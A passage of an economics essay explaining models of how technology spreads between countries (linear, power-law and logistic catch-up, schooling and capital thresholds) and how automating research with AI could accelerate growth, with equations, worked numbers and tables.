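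Other methods give smaller foreign shares for large economies. David Coe and Elhanan Helpman related productivity to each country's own research and to the research of the countries it imports from. From their results, Keller calculates that foreign research accounts for about a fifth of the combined effect in the seven largest industrial economies, and three fifths in smaller rich countries. In these studies, foreign ideas matter most to small countries, but estimates of how much they matter to large ones differ.

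The diffusion rates themselves are even less certain. These are some of the 1995 figures, as annual rates:

| Ideas reaching | From Germany | From the United Kingdom | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.625 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| United Kingdom | 0.021 | 0.178 | 0.002 |
| United States | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Taken literally, the estimates mean that an American idea takes 200 years on average (1/0.005) to reach Germany and 34 years to spread at home. In the 1999 version, according to Keller, the average rate between countries is 0.088, a lag of about 11 years, and the rate at home is fixed at 17.7, a lag of three weeks. An inventor's decision to patent abroad also depends on fees, legal protection and the size of the improvement, so the estimated lags change with how the model treats these factors. The patent data support the view that ideas spread faster within countries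 than between them, but they are a poor guide to how long it takes.

### When foreign ideas help only researchers

In the common-stock and network models, local producers can eventually use foreign ideas. Keller distinguishes this use of foreign technology from research spillovers, in which foreign ideas make a country's own researchers more productive. Firms often get foreign technology by importing a machine that contains it, without understanding how the machine works. Keller regards this as the weaker kind of diffusion, since learning enough from foreign technology to invent something new suggests full mastery of it. However, using foreign designs is more effective than research spillovers at keeping countries' growth rates together.

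To separate the effects, suppose that two countries learn from each other's ideas but can produce only with designs that they have invented themselves. An illustrative idea production function for country i, whose partner is country j, is

dA_i/dt = R_i^λ A_i^φd A_j^φf

The exponent φd measures how much domestic ideas help research, and φf measures how much foreign ideas do. Dividing by A_i gives country i's growth rate:

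g_i = R_i^λ A_i^(φd−1) A_j^φf

Let its research effort grow at the rate n_i. Taking logarithms and differentiating, as in the closed economy, gives

growth rate of g_i = λn_i − (1−φd)g_i + φf g_j

Growth is steady in both countries when the right-hand side is zero for each of them:

(1−φd) g₁ = λn₁ + φf g₂

(1−φd) g₂ = λn₂ + φf g₁

If λ is 1, φd is 0 and φf is 0.5, and research effort grows 4% a year in country 1 and 1% in country 2, the equations become g₁ = 4 + 0.5g₂ and g₂ = 1 + 0.5g₁, in percentage points. Substituting the second into the first gives g₁ = 4.5 + 0.25g₁, so country 1 grows permanently at 6% a year and country 2 at 4%.

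Without the spillover, the countries would have grown at 4% and 1%. Both grow faster when they learn from each other, and the difference narrows from three points to two. The productivity ratio then grows about sevenfold in a century instead of about twentyfold, but it still rises without limit. Three of country 2's four points of growth come from country 1's ideas, so even a country that gets most of its growth from foreign knowledge can fall behind permanently.

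Subtracting one steady-growth equation from the other gives the difference in growth rates for any values of the exponents that allow steady growth:

g₁ − g₂ = λ(n₁ − n₂) / (1 − φd + φf)

A stronger spillover shrinks the difference by making the denominator larger. The difference disappears only if the two research efforts grow at the same rate. Falling behind helps country 2's researchers because they have more foreign ideas to learn from relative to their own. But with φf at 0.5, doubling country 1's stock of ideas raises the output of country 2's researchers by only about 40%, and they still have to do their own research to make each discovery.

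The result changes if producers in country 2 can also copy country 1's designs. Suppose they close a share σ of the productivity gap each year, in addition to what they gain from local inventions, while researchers in country 1 still learn only from what country 2 itself invents. Country 1 still grows at 6%, and country 2's own inventions still grow at 4%. But copied designs grow as fast as country 1's productivity, so they eventually make up most of what country 2 produces, and its growth rate rises to 6%. With a σ of 2%, Howitt's formula puts country 2's productivity at a quarter of country 1's (2/8). Any σ above zero gives the same growth rate.

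When countries' research efforts keep growing at different rates, the countries share a growth rate only if their producers can use designs from abroad. It is not enough for foreign ideas to inspire local researchers.

There is an exception when research effort is constant. Gross and Klein (2023), in *Innovation-driven growth in a multi-country world*, use a related idea production function in which the exponents on local and worldwide ideas add to one. In the two-country equation with φd + φf = 1 and constant effort, the growth rate of g_i reduces to φf(g_j − g_i). The slower country therefore speeds up and the faster one slows down until their rates are equal, even if no designs cross the border. Gross and Klein compare the countries to two skaters pulling a sled on elastic cords, where the one who gets ahead soon has to pull more of the weight.

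But their model is not a pure case of inspiration, because its global ideas link the countries' productivity directly as well as through research. Producers everywhere can use a global idea, such as the computer. Other ideas in the model are local, such as a way of building a tunnel through a particular landscape.

### What the quantitative models assume

Klenow and Rodriguez-Clare combined earlier growth models to account for differences in income between countries. In their hybrid model, international flows of knowledge keep countries' growth rates from diverging, while a country's policies and barriers to adopting technology affect its level of income. With realistic parameters, most of the world's income above subsistence depends on knowledge that has spread between countries. But according to Gross and Klein, if the model allowed population growth to differ between countries, productivity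 would grow faster in those with faster population growth. Jones's common stock of ideas rules out this link.

The models also differ in what would raise the world growth rate. In Howitt's model, as Gross and Klein point out, each country makes a fixed contribution to the frontier regardless of its size, so doubling the number of countries would double world growth, while doubling every country's population would leave it unchanged. In Gross and Klein's own model, a larger world population raises the growth rate, though each further increase in population raises it by less. Moving people from a country with little effective research per head to one with more would also raise it, provided that the country they move to contributes positively to world growth.

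Recent models combine the flow of ideas with trade in goods, which lets economists use detailed trade data to estimate their effects. In one approach, producers learn from the foreign firms whose goods compete in their market, so the growth of a country's knowledge depends on which countries it trades with and how much they know. Opening to trade then raises growth temporarily and the level of knowledge permanently. Cai, Li and Santacreu also distinguish between industries, using patent citations to trace which industries learn from which. In their simulations, faster diffusion of knowledge moves resources between countries and industries, and this reallocation affects aggregate innovation and growth.

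Gross and Klein observe that countries converge to a common growth rate in every multi-country endogenous growth model they know of. They consider this highly desirable because, if growth rates differed permanently, the fastest-growing country's share of world output would approach 100%, and economists could not calculate a balanced growth path on which the other countries still mattered. Modellers thus have a technical motive for choosing assumptions that lead to equal growth rates, so the popularity of those assumptions is only weak evidence that they are true.

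## How fast diffusion must be when the frontier grows steadily

Suppose the frontier's growth rate rises from 2% to 10% a year and stays there, whether because the leading countries do more research or because they find a better way to do it. Other countries then have to adopt ideas faster to keep their relative positions. If they don't, the outcome depends on how much falling behind speeds up a country's growth.

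A country's productivity relative to the frontier, a, stays constant when the country and the frontier grow at the same rate. If a country that is far enough behind can reach any growth rate by copying, there is always a value of a at which this happens, and faster frontier growth only lowers that value. If growth by copying has a maximum rate, the country keeps falling further behind when the frontier grows fast enough. Economists have proposed catch-up equations of both kinds.

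### Linear catch-up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from evidence that more educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier, because they could judge from technical journals which ones were promising. A less educated farmer was wise to wait until better-educated friends had shown that a technique was profitable. Nelson and Phelps concluded that education speeds up the spread of technology, and they proposed two simple models of how it does so.

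One has a fixed adoption lag. A country uses the technology that was at the frontier D years ago, and D is shorter if its managers are better educated. The country always grows at g, and its relative productivity is

a = e^(−gD)

When the frontier grows at 2% a year, a country with half the frontier's productivity lags it by about 35 years. If frontier growth rises to 10% and the lag stays the same, the country ends up at 3% of the frontier's productivity. To stay at half, it would have to cut the lag to 7 years.

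Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with this model because they thought the lag should depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. By catching up, a country 35 years behind could double its productivity if the frontier grows at 2%, but could raise it 32-fold if the frontier grows at 10%. In their other model, productivity therefore rises each year by a fixed share of the gap. Howitt later derived this catch-up equation, with the steady state a* = σ/(σ+g), from firms' research decisions.

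When g rises from 2% to 10%, relative productivity falls from 0.50 to 0.17 in a country with σ at 2%, and from 0.75 to 0.375 in a country with σ at 6%. Both countries end up growing at 10% a year without any change in σ. Their adoption lags shrink from 35 years to 18 and from 14 to 10, respectively, because each adoption brings a larger gain when the unused ideas are worth more.

The country with σ at 2% still grows at 2% just after the frontier speeds up. Ten years later it grows at 5.4%, and after thirty years at 9.3%. By then its relative productivity has fallen to 0.18, but its actual productivity is 3.4 times what it would have been with the slower frontier. In the linear model, faster frontier growth widens the ratio between countries but makes the follower richer than it would otherwise have been.

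Keeping a constant is more demanding. Rearranging the steady state gives

σ = ga / (1−a)

so σ has to rise in proportion to g. The country at 0.50 would need to raise σ from 2% to 10%, and the country at 0.75 from 6% to 30%. In Howitt's model, the average sector in the second country would then have to move to frontier technology about every three years instead of every 17.

A faster frontier also raises the return on better adoption. If σ rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, long-run productivity rises by about 5% when g is 2% and by about 8% when g is 10%. If the frontier is stationary, raising σ brings no long-run gain, because any country with a positive σ eventually catches up completely. Nelson and Phelps therefore argued that a society should build more human capital relative to machines when technology is advancing faster.

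A country can also respond by doing more research of its own. Nam and Kim (2025), in *Limits of Knowledge Spillovers*, combine linear catch-up with knowledge that each government pays for out of taxes. If a country's own research contributes growth of g_i, the steady state becomes

a* = σ / (σ + g − g_i)

Faster diffusion raises a*, but whatever the diffusion speed, the country catches up with the frontier only if its own investment could support growth at rate g. A country that relied on copying would therefore stay behind even if the leader did nothing to protect its technology.

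### Catch-up as a power law

The model in Acemoglu's lectures also lets a country reach any growth rate if it falls far enough behind. Its growth rate is

η z / a^φ

Here z is a country's spending on technology relative to its own technology level, and η is the productivity of that spending. The symbol φ measured the effect of past ideas on research in the idea production function, but here it measures the strength of catch-up. If a country's relative productivity halves, the same z produces 2^φ times as much growth, because a country further behind has more existing technology to draw on.

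Setting growth equal to g gives

a* = (ηz/g)^(1/φ)

This is positive for any g, so there is no threshold, but the loss of relative productivity can be large. A fivefold rise in g requires each unit of spending to yield five times as much. If φ is 2, the country's relative productivity has to fall to 45% of its former level. If φ is 0.5, it has to fall to 4%, which would take a country from half the frontier's productivity to a fiftieth. Far from the frontier, linear catch-up behaves like a power law with φ equal to 1, because (1−a)/a is then close to 1/a.

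To keep its position, a country has to raise z in proportion to g. In this model a constant z means a constant share of output, so if g rose fivefold, a country that spends 3% of its output on adopting technology would have to spend 15%. It could repeat such increases only a limited number of times, because the share can't exceed 100%.

These calculations hold z fixed, but in Acemoglu's model firms choose it. They invest in new technology until the cost of one more adoption equals the present value of the profits from it. When the frontier speeds up and the country falls behind, adoption becomes cheaper and firms spend more. However, faster growth raises the interest rate, which lowers the present value of future profits. If the interest rate is 2% plus the growth rate, a rise in g from 2% to 10% raises it from 4% to 12%, and firms increase their spending on technology by two thirds as a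 share of output. This extra spending offsets only part of the loss in relative productivity, which, with φ at 1, falls from 0.50 to 0.17, compared with 0.10 if spending had not responded.

### Logistic catch-up

The study of 84 countries that Irmen cites, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, considers an equation with a maximum rate of growth by copying:

growth rate = g_i + c(1−a)

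The parameter c measures how well the country absorbs foreign technology. Since 1−a can't be more than 1, copying adds at most c to growth, however far behind the country is. This is called logistic diffusion, after the S-shaped curve it can produce.

The steady state is

a* = 1 − (g − g_i)/c

as long as g is below c + g_i. With g_i at 0.5% and c at 4%, the country settles at 0.625 when the frontier grows at 2%, and at 0.125 when it grows at 4%. Above 4.5% there is no steady state. If the frontier grows at 5%, the country's growth rises towards 4.5% and never reaches 5%, so relative productivity falls towards zero.

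The following table compares steady-state relative productivity under the different equations, with everything except g held fixed.

| Catch-up process | g = 2% | g = 4% | g = 5% | g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag of 35 years | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.177 | 0.031 |
| Linear, σ = 2% | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.167 |
| Linear, σ = 6% | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.545 | 0.375 |
| Power law, φ = 2 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.316 | 0.224 |
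| Power law, φ = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Logistic, g_i = 0.5%, c = 4% | 0.625 | 0.125 | No steady state | No steady state |

For a to stay constant as g rises, every row requires a similar change. The lag has to shrink in inverse proportion to g, or σ or z has to rise in proportion to g. In the logistic case, c has to rise in proportion to g − g_i, from 4% to about 25% if g reaches 10%. A country that doesn't manage this still shares the frontier's growth rate under linear or power-law catch-up, but under logistic catch-up it does so only if c is more than 9.5% when g is 10%.

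A country just above the threshold is hard to distinguish from one just below it. The next table shows the same logistic country after g rises from 2% to either 4% or 5%.

| Years after the rise | a if g = 4% | Country's growth | a if g = 5% | Country's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 2.0% | 0.63 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 0.33 | 3.2% | 0.23 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.24 | 3.5% | 0.13 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 0.18 | 3.8% | 0.06 | 4.3% |
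| Long run | 0.125 | 4.0% | 0 | 4.5% |

When the frontier grows at 4%, the result is level divergence, although after a century the country is still growing half a percentage point more slowly than the frontier. When the frontier grows at 5%, the result is growth-rate divergence, and the country keeps falling further behind even though its own growth more than doubles.

### Why copying might have a speed limit

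Benhabib and Spiegel trace the difference between the equations to the cost of imitation. In a model by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, the cost is proportional to a power of the follower's relative position, a. The cost approaches zero as a falls, so a given budget can pay for any amount of growth if the follower is far enough behind, as in Acemoglu's model. Benhabib and Spiegel change the cost to a fixed minimum divided by 1−a. A country at half the frontier's level pays twice the minimum for each imitation, and one at 90% pays ten times the minimum. Both versions make copying more expensive close to the frontier, but in the logistic version even the most backward country has to pay the minimum, which limits how fast it can grow.

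A speed limit therefore exists as long as adoption eventually stops getting easier as a country falls further behind, even if it never gets harder. A minimum adoption cost seems plausible, since firms have to master and adapt even old methods.

Being far from the frontier may also make adoption harder. Susanto Basu and David Weil argue that technology developed for countries with a lot of capital per worker may be of little use where capital is scarce. Messinis and Ahmed (2010), in *Cognitive skills, innovation and technology diffusion*, add that new technologies often come in clusters and may not fit a country's existing technology or social values. If firms learn from others that have already adopted, adoption is fastest in the middle of the process, because there are few adopters to learn from early on and few firms left to persuade later.

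Linear and logistic catch-up are almost indistinguishable near the frontier. With σ and c both at 4% and no domestic innovation, a country at 90% of the frontier's productivity gains 0.40% of the frontier level a year under linear catch-up and 0.36% under logistic. A country at 10% gains 3.6% of the frontier level under linear catch-up but only 0.36% under logistic. Parallel growth among rich countries is therefore weak evidence for linear catch-up, and useful evidence has to come from countries far behind the frontier.

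### Evidence for a limit

To let the data choose, Benhabib and Spiegel put both shapes into one equation:

growth rate = g_i + (c/s)(1 − a^s)

Catch-up is linear if s is −1 and logistic if s is 1. If s is positive, growth from copying cannot exceed c/s, but if s is zero or negative, a country can reach any growth rate by falling far enough behind.

They fitted this equation to productivity growth between 1960 and 1995, assuming that both innovation and absorption rise with the logarithm of average schooling. Using schooling in 1960, they estimated s at 2.3 or 3.2, depending on whether the equation included a constant. Using average schooling over the period, they got about 1.2 either way. The linear value of −1 is more than two standard errors below every estimate. But the 1960 estimates differ from zero only at the 10% significance level, and the period-average estimates don't differ from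 it significantly. The evidence against linear catch-up is therefore stronger than the evidence for a speed limit, since a slightly negative s would also keep growth rates equal.

The schooling threshold that Irmen cites, 1.78 years in 1960, comes from Benhabib and Spiegel's preferred estimates. Of the 27 countries below it, 22 grew more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. Of the other 57 countries, which include the United States, 44 grew faster than it did. Benhabib and Spiegel kept the result for the 27 countries in the version they published in 2005.

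The pattern is striking, but Benhabib and Spiegel did not present it as a formal test, and they had estimated the threshold from the same data. Other versions of the equation gave thresholds between 1.3 and 2.8 years of schooling. One version gave no threshold because its estimates implied, implausibly, that schooling reduces innovation. When Benhabib and Spiegel controlled for geography, life expectancy and openness to trade, the catch-up effect remained, but the separate effect of schooling on innovation weakened. Part of the apparent effect of low schooling may therefore come from other disadvantages.

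By 1995, rising American schooling had raised the threshold to 1.95 years. Only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it, and Benhabib and Spiegel concluded that most of the world was not in a permanent trap. That conclusion depends on how fast the frontier was growing. In their equation, the fastest growth a country can reach is proportional to the logarithm of its schooling. If the frontier's growth doubled with no change in schooling anywhere, the 1960 threshold would rise from 1.78 years to 1.78², or 3.2 years. If growth tripled, the threshold would be 5.6 years, and if it rose fivefold, about 18 years, which is more than adults average in any country. Faster frontier growth could therefore put most countries back below a threshold that nearly all of them have passed. These figures are only illustrative, since the fitted equation puts American productivity growth at 0.7%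 a year when it was actually 1.5%.

Later studies also find that skills matter, but they don't settle the shape of catch-up. Messinis and Ahmed retested the model on 70 countries between 1970 and 2003. They replaced years of schooling with an index based on completed secondary education, scientific output and trade in educational computer equipment, and found that this index fitted the logistic model better than other measures of human capital. But they considered only the linear and logistic shapes, so their results can't show whether s is positive or negative. Stoellinger (2023) finds two thresholds in human capital, which divide countries into three groups. Distance from the frontier raises growth most in the middle group, as expected if the least skilled countries can't use foreign technology and the most skilled rely more on their own innovation.

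Xu (2000), in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*, studies one channel of diffusion, the technology that American multinationals transferred to 40 countries between 1966 and 1994. The transfers contributed to productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones. Xu concludes that a country needs a minimum level of human capital to benefit.

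### Thresholds in capital

Capital may limit adoption as well. In Parello and Venturini's *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, each country's investment in machines also produces knowledge, and output is proportional to capital in a country that learns nothing from abroad (an AK model). Firms in a follower country can pay to adapt the leader's knowledge, at a cost that rises with the ratio of the leader's capital per worker to their own. The cost exceeds the benefit if the ratio is too high, and there is too little left to learn if it is too close to 1. Firms adopt only when the ratio is between these limits, and otherwise the country grows entirely on its own.

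Here, a country that passes the threshold no longer gets any growth from abroad, whereas under logistic catch-up it would still get c percentage points.

Parello and Venturini illustrate the model with a capital ratio of about 67, roughly that between the United States and China in 1978. Their parameters make adoption worthwhile at any ratio from 1.05 to 84, and the two countries then grow at a common rate of 1%. A 1% improvement in the leader's efficiency would raise its growth only to about 1.1% but push the steady-state ratio up to the limit of 84. The ratio would take centuries to get there, because half of any adjustment takes 169 years, but any larger rise in frontier growth would eventually end adoption. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust the calibration, which gives foreign knowledge a very small effect to match slow convergence in the data.

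Their statistical estimates give a very different limit. Using data for 1950 to 2019, they find that a larger capital gap goes with faster growth as long as the United States has less than about 4.3 times the follower's capital per person, which means the follower has at least roughly a quarter of the American level. Beyond that, the estimated effect is about a third as large and not statistically different from zero, but it is imprecise, so the data don't rule out some benefit from backwardness in the poorest countries. By this estimate, China in 1978 would have been far outside the range where a country can learn from the frontier, yet it then grew much faster than the United States for decades.

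When Parello and Venturini control for gaps in income and productivity, the capital gap no longer has a separate effect among countries within the limit. They take this to mean that capital works by helping to close the other two gaps. It could equally mean that countries catch up in productivity for other reasons and that capital only reflects how far they have caught up.

*Productive Public Spending, Knowledge Spillovers and Convergence* (Federico and Parello, 2025) finds a similar threshold with a different statistical method, which is somewhat reassuring, though the two studies share an author and a theoretical framework. In 110 mostly developing countries between 1970 and 2019, foreign knowledge had little effect on growth until a country's capital stock per person reached a fifth of the American level. Public investment raised growth only in countries below the threshold. The paper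 concludes that a government can get its country past the threshold if it keeps investing for long enough.

Such a threshold moves as the leader grows, so a rise in g makes it harder to reach. Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's capital per person and needs a fifth. If its capital per person grows two percentage points a year faster than the leader's, it reaches the threshold in 35 years. If the leader's growth rises by one point and the country's own growth doesn't change, it takes 69 years. If the leader's growth rises by two points or more, the country never reaches the threshold.

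The divergence in incomes since the middle of the nineteenth century may be an example of such a deadline. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes attribute the divergence to modern R&D, their term for a new, more scientific way of producing innovations. They argue that once modern R&D exists, a country may have only a limited time to create the institutions that support it. The skills for adoption get harder to supply as the gap widens, so a reform that would have worked early on may fail later. Linear catch-up has no such deadline, because a country that raises σ a century late is poorer in the meantime but ends up at the same relative position as one that raised it immediately.

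## What changes when capital does the research

So far the frontier's growth rate g has been steady, apart from a single jump to a higher level. A steady rate is reasonable when people do the research, because steady growth equals n/β, and n, the growth rate of their research effort, cannot exceed population growth for ever. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) analyses what happens when machines take over research tasks. An economy can build machines out of its own output, so research effort then grows with output instead of population. New ideas raise output, part of the extra output buys more research capital, and that capital produces further ideas.

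### Research effort that grows with output

Take a closed economy in which output is productivity times labour (Y = AL). If it saves a constant share of its output, its capital stock grows as fast as output in the long run. Suppose that capital does all the research, so that it replaces researchers in the idea production function. Research effort then grows at g + n, where n now stands for population growth. Steady growth still requires research effort to grow at βg, so

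βg = g + n

g = n / (β−1)

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature revised for publication in 2026, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take β to be about 3, based on work by Bloom and colleagues. Automating research then raises long-run growth from n/3 to n/2, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows 1% a year. Each percentage point of productivity growth now adds one point to the growth of research effort, but each further point of productivity growth requires research effort to grow three points faster. They conclude that automating research may not transform growth by itself.

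They do expect a burst of growth on the way to that modest long-run rate. They estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American output, so it has plenty of room to grow.

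If β is below 1, the arithmetic reverses. Each point of productivity growth pays for more research than the next point needs, and the growth rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues set λ to 1, so this is the case of a positive φ. In its simplest form, with productivity standing in for research capital, their equation is

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

The equation's solution reaches infinity after 1/(φg₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With φ at 0.5, an economy that starts at 2% growth gets there in 100 years. A technology that starts by doubling every year (a continuous rate of 69%) gets there in about three. Real productivity can't become infinite, so the equation must fail before that date, but it may describe a long stretch of acceleration first.

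Growth can also explode when machines do only part of the work, as long as they do enough of it in both research and production. Let α be capital's exponent in production and ξ its exponent in research. The condition is then

ξ / (1−α) > β

This condition applies when λ is 1. Trammell found a mistake in the original proof and supplied a correct one. With half the tasks in each activity automated, the left-hand side is 1, which satisfies the condition if β is 0.5 but is far too low if β is 3.1. If β is 3.1, capital's exponent in production would have to exceed 0.68, about twice its usual value, even with research fully automated.

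### A condition with several kinds of research

One β for the whole economy hides large differences between fields, and the fields that improve AI are unusual. Davidson and colleagues therefore model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. The work that AI can do, or AI labour, depends on three quantities:

AI labour = S × H × K

K is the amount spent on computing capital, H is the computation that a given amount of spending buys, and S is the work that software gets out of a given amount of computation. Hardware research raises H and software research raises S. All other research raises A, the productivity of the general economy.

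Let f be the share of an activity's tasks that AI performs, with a subscript for software research (S), hardware research (H), other research (A) or the production of ordinary goods and services (Y). f_Y includes only tasks that would otherwise need human labour. The number of people is constant.

Now suppose that AI labour grows at a rate x. Effort in software research grows at f_S x, which supports software growth of f_S x/β_S. In the same way, hardware improves at f_H x/β_H and general productivity at f_A x/β_A. Output grows by f_Y x because AI does some of the productive work, and by a further f_A x/((1−α)β_A) because of better ideas. The division by 1−α is there because higher productivity also leads the economy to accumulate more ordinary machines and buildings, whose share in production is α. Spending on computing capital keeps pace with output. Adding up the growth of S, H and K gives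 the new growth rate of AI labour, which is higher than x if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The condition for explosive growth is that the sum exceeds 1. If the sum is exactly 1, AI labour can sustain constant growth without growth in human effort. If it is less than 1, growth dies out unless human effort grows, but the feedback multiplies the effect of that human effort by 1/(1 − sum). At a sum of 0.5, for example, the multiplier is 2.

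With β_S at about 1, β_H at 0.2, β_A at 3.1 and α at 1/3, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.48f_A > 1

The table applies it to several cases.

| Tasks that AI performs | Production | Software research | Hardware research | Other research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4% of every activity | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 16.7% of software and hardware research | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 |
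| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% of software research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% of other research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 100% of software research, 5% of the rest | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.32 |

The thresholds of 13%, 17% and 20% are low mainly because of hardware. A 1% increase in research effort eventually makes chips 5% better, so AI labour can sustain its own growth by doing a fifth of chip research. Automating all research outside computing would get the economy less than halfway to the threshold, which agrees with Trammell and Korinek's result. They reach a more cautious conclusion mainly because research capital in their basic calculation becomes more plentiful but not better at research.

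The last row of the table matches a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, their model reaches a singularity (infinite output) within six years. The date depends on initial growth rates as well as the size of the sum. Software and chips already improve by tens of per cent a year, so a feedback loop through them starts fast, whereas one that ran only through general productivity would start at 1% or 2%. The simulation takes complete automation of software research as given, which is a much stronger assumption than 5% automation elsewhere.

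### How sure the sector estimates are

Hardware has a β of only 0.2, even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, because the research needed rose slowly compared with the progress it brought. The research needed for each doubling of transistor numbers rose 18-fold over some four decades, so research effort grew about 7% a year. Transistor numbers doubled every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives 0.2.

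Trammell and Korinek note that if the chip industry also benefited from ideas developed in other industries, its own researchers achieved less than this ratio suggests, and β_H is higher. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) instead adjusts r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles, which is roughly 1/β. In recent data, r for chip technology is about 5, but if researchers account for only 60% of the inputs to hardware research, automating their work gives an r of about 3. At that value, AI would have to do a third of hardware research to reach the threshold alone, not a fifth. Forethought then makes two more adjustments, based more on judgement than measurement. It doubles r because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, then lowers it to about 4 because easy improvements are running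 out.

The software estimate matters more for the six-year simulation, and it is less certain. Forethought reports r values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for a class of problem-solving programs. Its preferred estimate for AI software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. An r of 0.4 would reduce the software term in the last row of the table from 1.00 to 0.40 and the sum from 1.32 to 0.72, which is too low for an explosion. The sum stays above 1 only if r is above 0.68, which means a β_S below about 1.5. Forethought thinks there is about a 50% chance that automated software research would accelerate without more or better chips.

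These figures all come from human research, and the returns to AI research may be different. Spending more on human research adds separate brains that communicate slowly, while spending more on AI can also produce larger, better-integrated systems. An AI company can keep copying its best model, but a growing human research workforce has to draw in less able people. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that correcting for this decline in ability lowers β for the whole economy from about 3 to 1.7.

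Aghion and colleagues point out that if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, AI can't change which discoveries remain. It could still reduce the difficulty that comes from human limits, such as the years it takes to learn what is already known. Trammell and Korinek also raise the possibility that research needs information that only ordinary economic activity generates. Even a very large number of virtual researchers would then have to wait for the economy to supply it.

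### Tasks that machines cannot yet do

The condition treats f as a fixed number, which is accurate only if tasks can substitute for one another fairly well. Suppose AI performs 20% of hardware research, the threshold case. If an extra 1% of AI labour always adds 0.2% to research effort, then a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research effort 2.5-fold, and adding more AI labour can raise it without limit. Economists say such tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 1.

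With an elasticity of 0.5, each task depends more on the others. The first 1% of extra AI labour still adds 0.2%, but a tenfold increase adds only 22%, and no increase can add more than 25%. The tenfold increase also reduces AI labour's effective share f from 20% to 2.4%. The explosion would stall long before it became visible in economic statistics, unless AI learned to do some of the remaining tasks.

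In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the remaining tasks weak links. They calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Software is about 2% of American output, and making it infinitely productive would add about 2% to output if the elasticity is 0.5. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of output would raise output by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. This second result depends heavily on the elasticity, since the gain is 50% at 0.5 and output more than triples at 0.75.

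However, the set of automated tasks grows over time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their machines had kept improving, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed. The economists had ChatGPT estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". Under other assumptions about the elasticity, the loss ranges from 57% to more than all of the growth.

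Jones and Tonetti then let automation continue, in research as well as production, with a β of 3. In one simulation, machines improve relative to people at the rate seen across American business. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In another simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

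The slower simulation looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over the last tasks. We can't tell the outcome from the early figures, just as we can't for the two countries in the table of level and growth-rate divergence.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example of a weak link. Computers invert matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks slow the process but find that they don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Both sides therefore agree that no fixed share of automated tasks, whether 20% or 90%, guarantees explosive growth when tasks are strong complements. They disagree about how soon AI will learn the remaining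 tasks. Aghion and colleagues worry about inputs that no amount of intelligence can improve much. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics limits how efficient a power plant can be.

Incentives could also hold growth back. An innovator earns a profit only until the next innovation replaces theirs. In a variant of Aghion and colleagues' model, machines complete the first stage of each invention, but people still have to complete the second. As the machines speed up, each invention is profitable for a shorter time, so firms fund less human research and growth can fall.

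### How long each round takes

The equations for explosive growth treat feedback as continuous, as if every improvement immediately sped up the next. In practice, an AI company has to design, train and deploy a model before it can help build a successor. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that, however large the improvement in each round, growth can't reach infinity by any finite date unless the generation time falls towards zero fast enough.

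Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers run on computers and their work doubles computer speed, the next doubling takes them half as long. When the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no round can take less than three months, the process settles at four doublings a year. Computer speed then grows exponentially, increasing sixteenfold each year instead of by the 41% a year that a two-year doubling implies.

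Ord thinks a floor of this kind is likely. A company can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a new training method takes months and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. Trammell and Korinek discuss a related limit, which is that if researchers have to run experiments one after another, adding more researchers raises the growth rate only up to some maximum.

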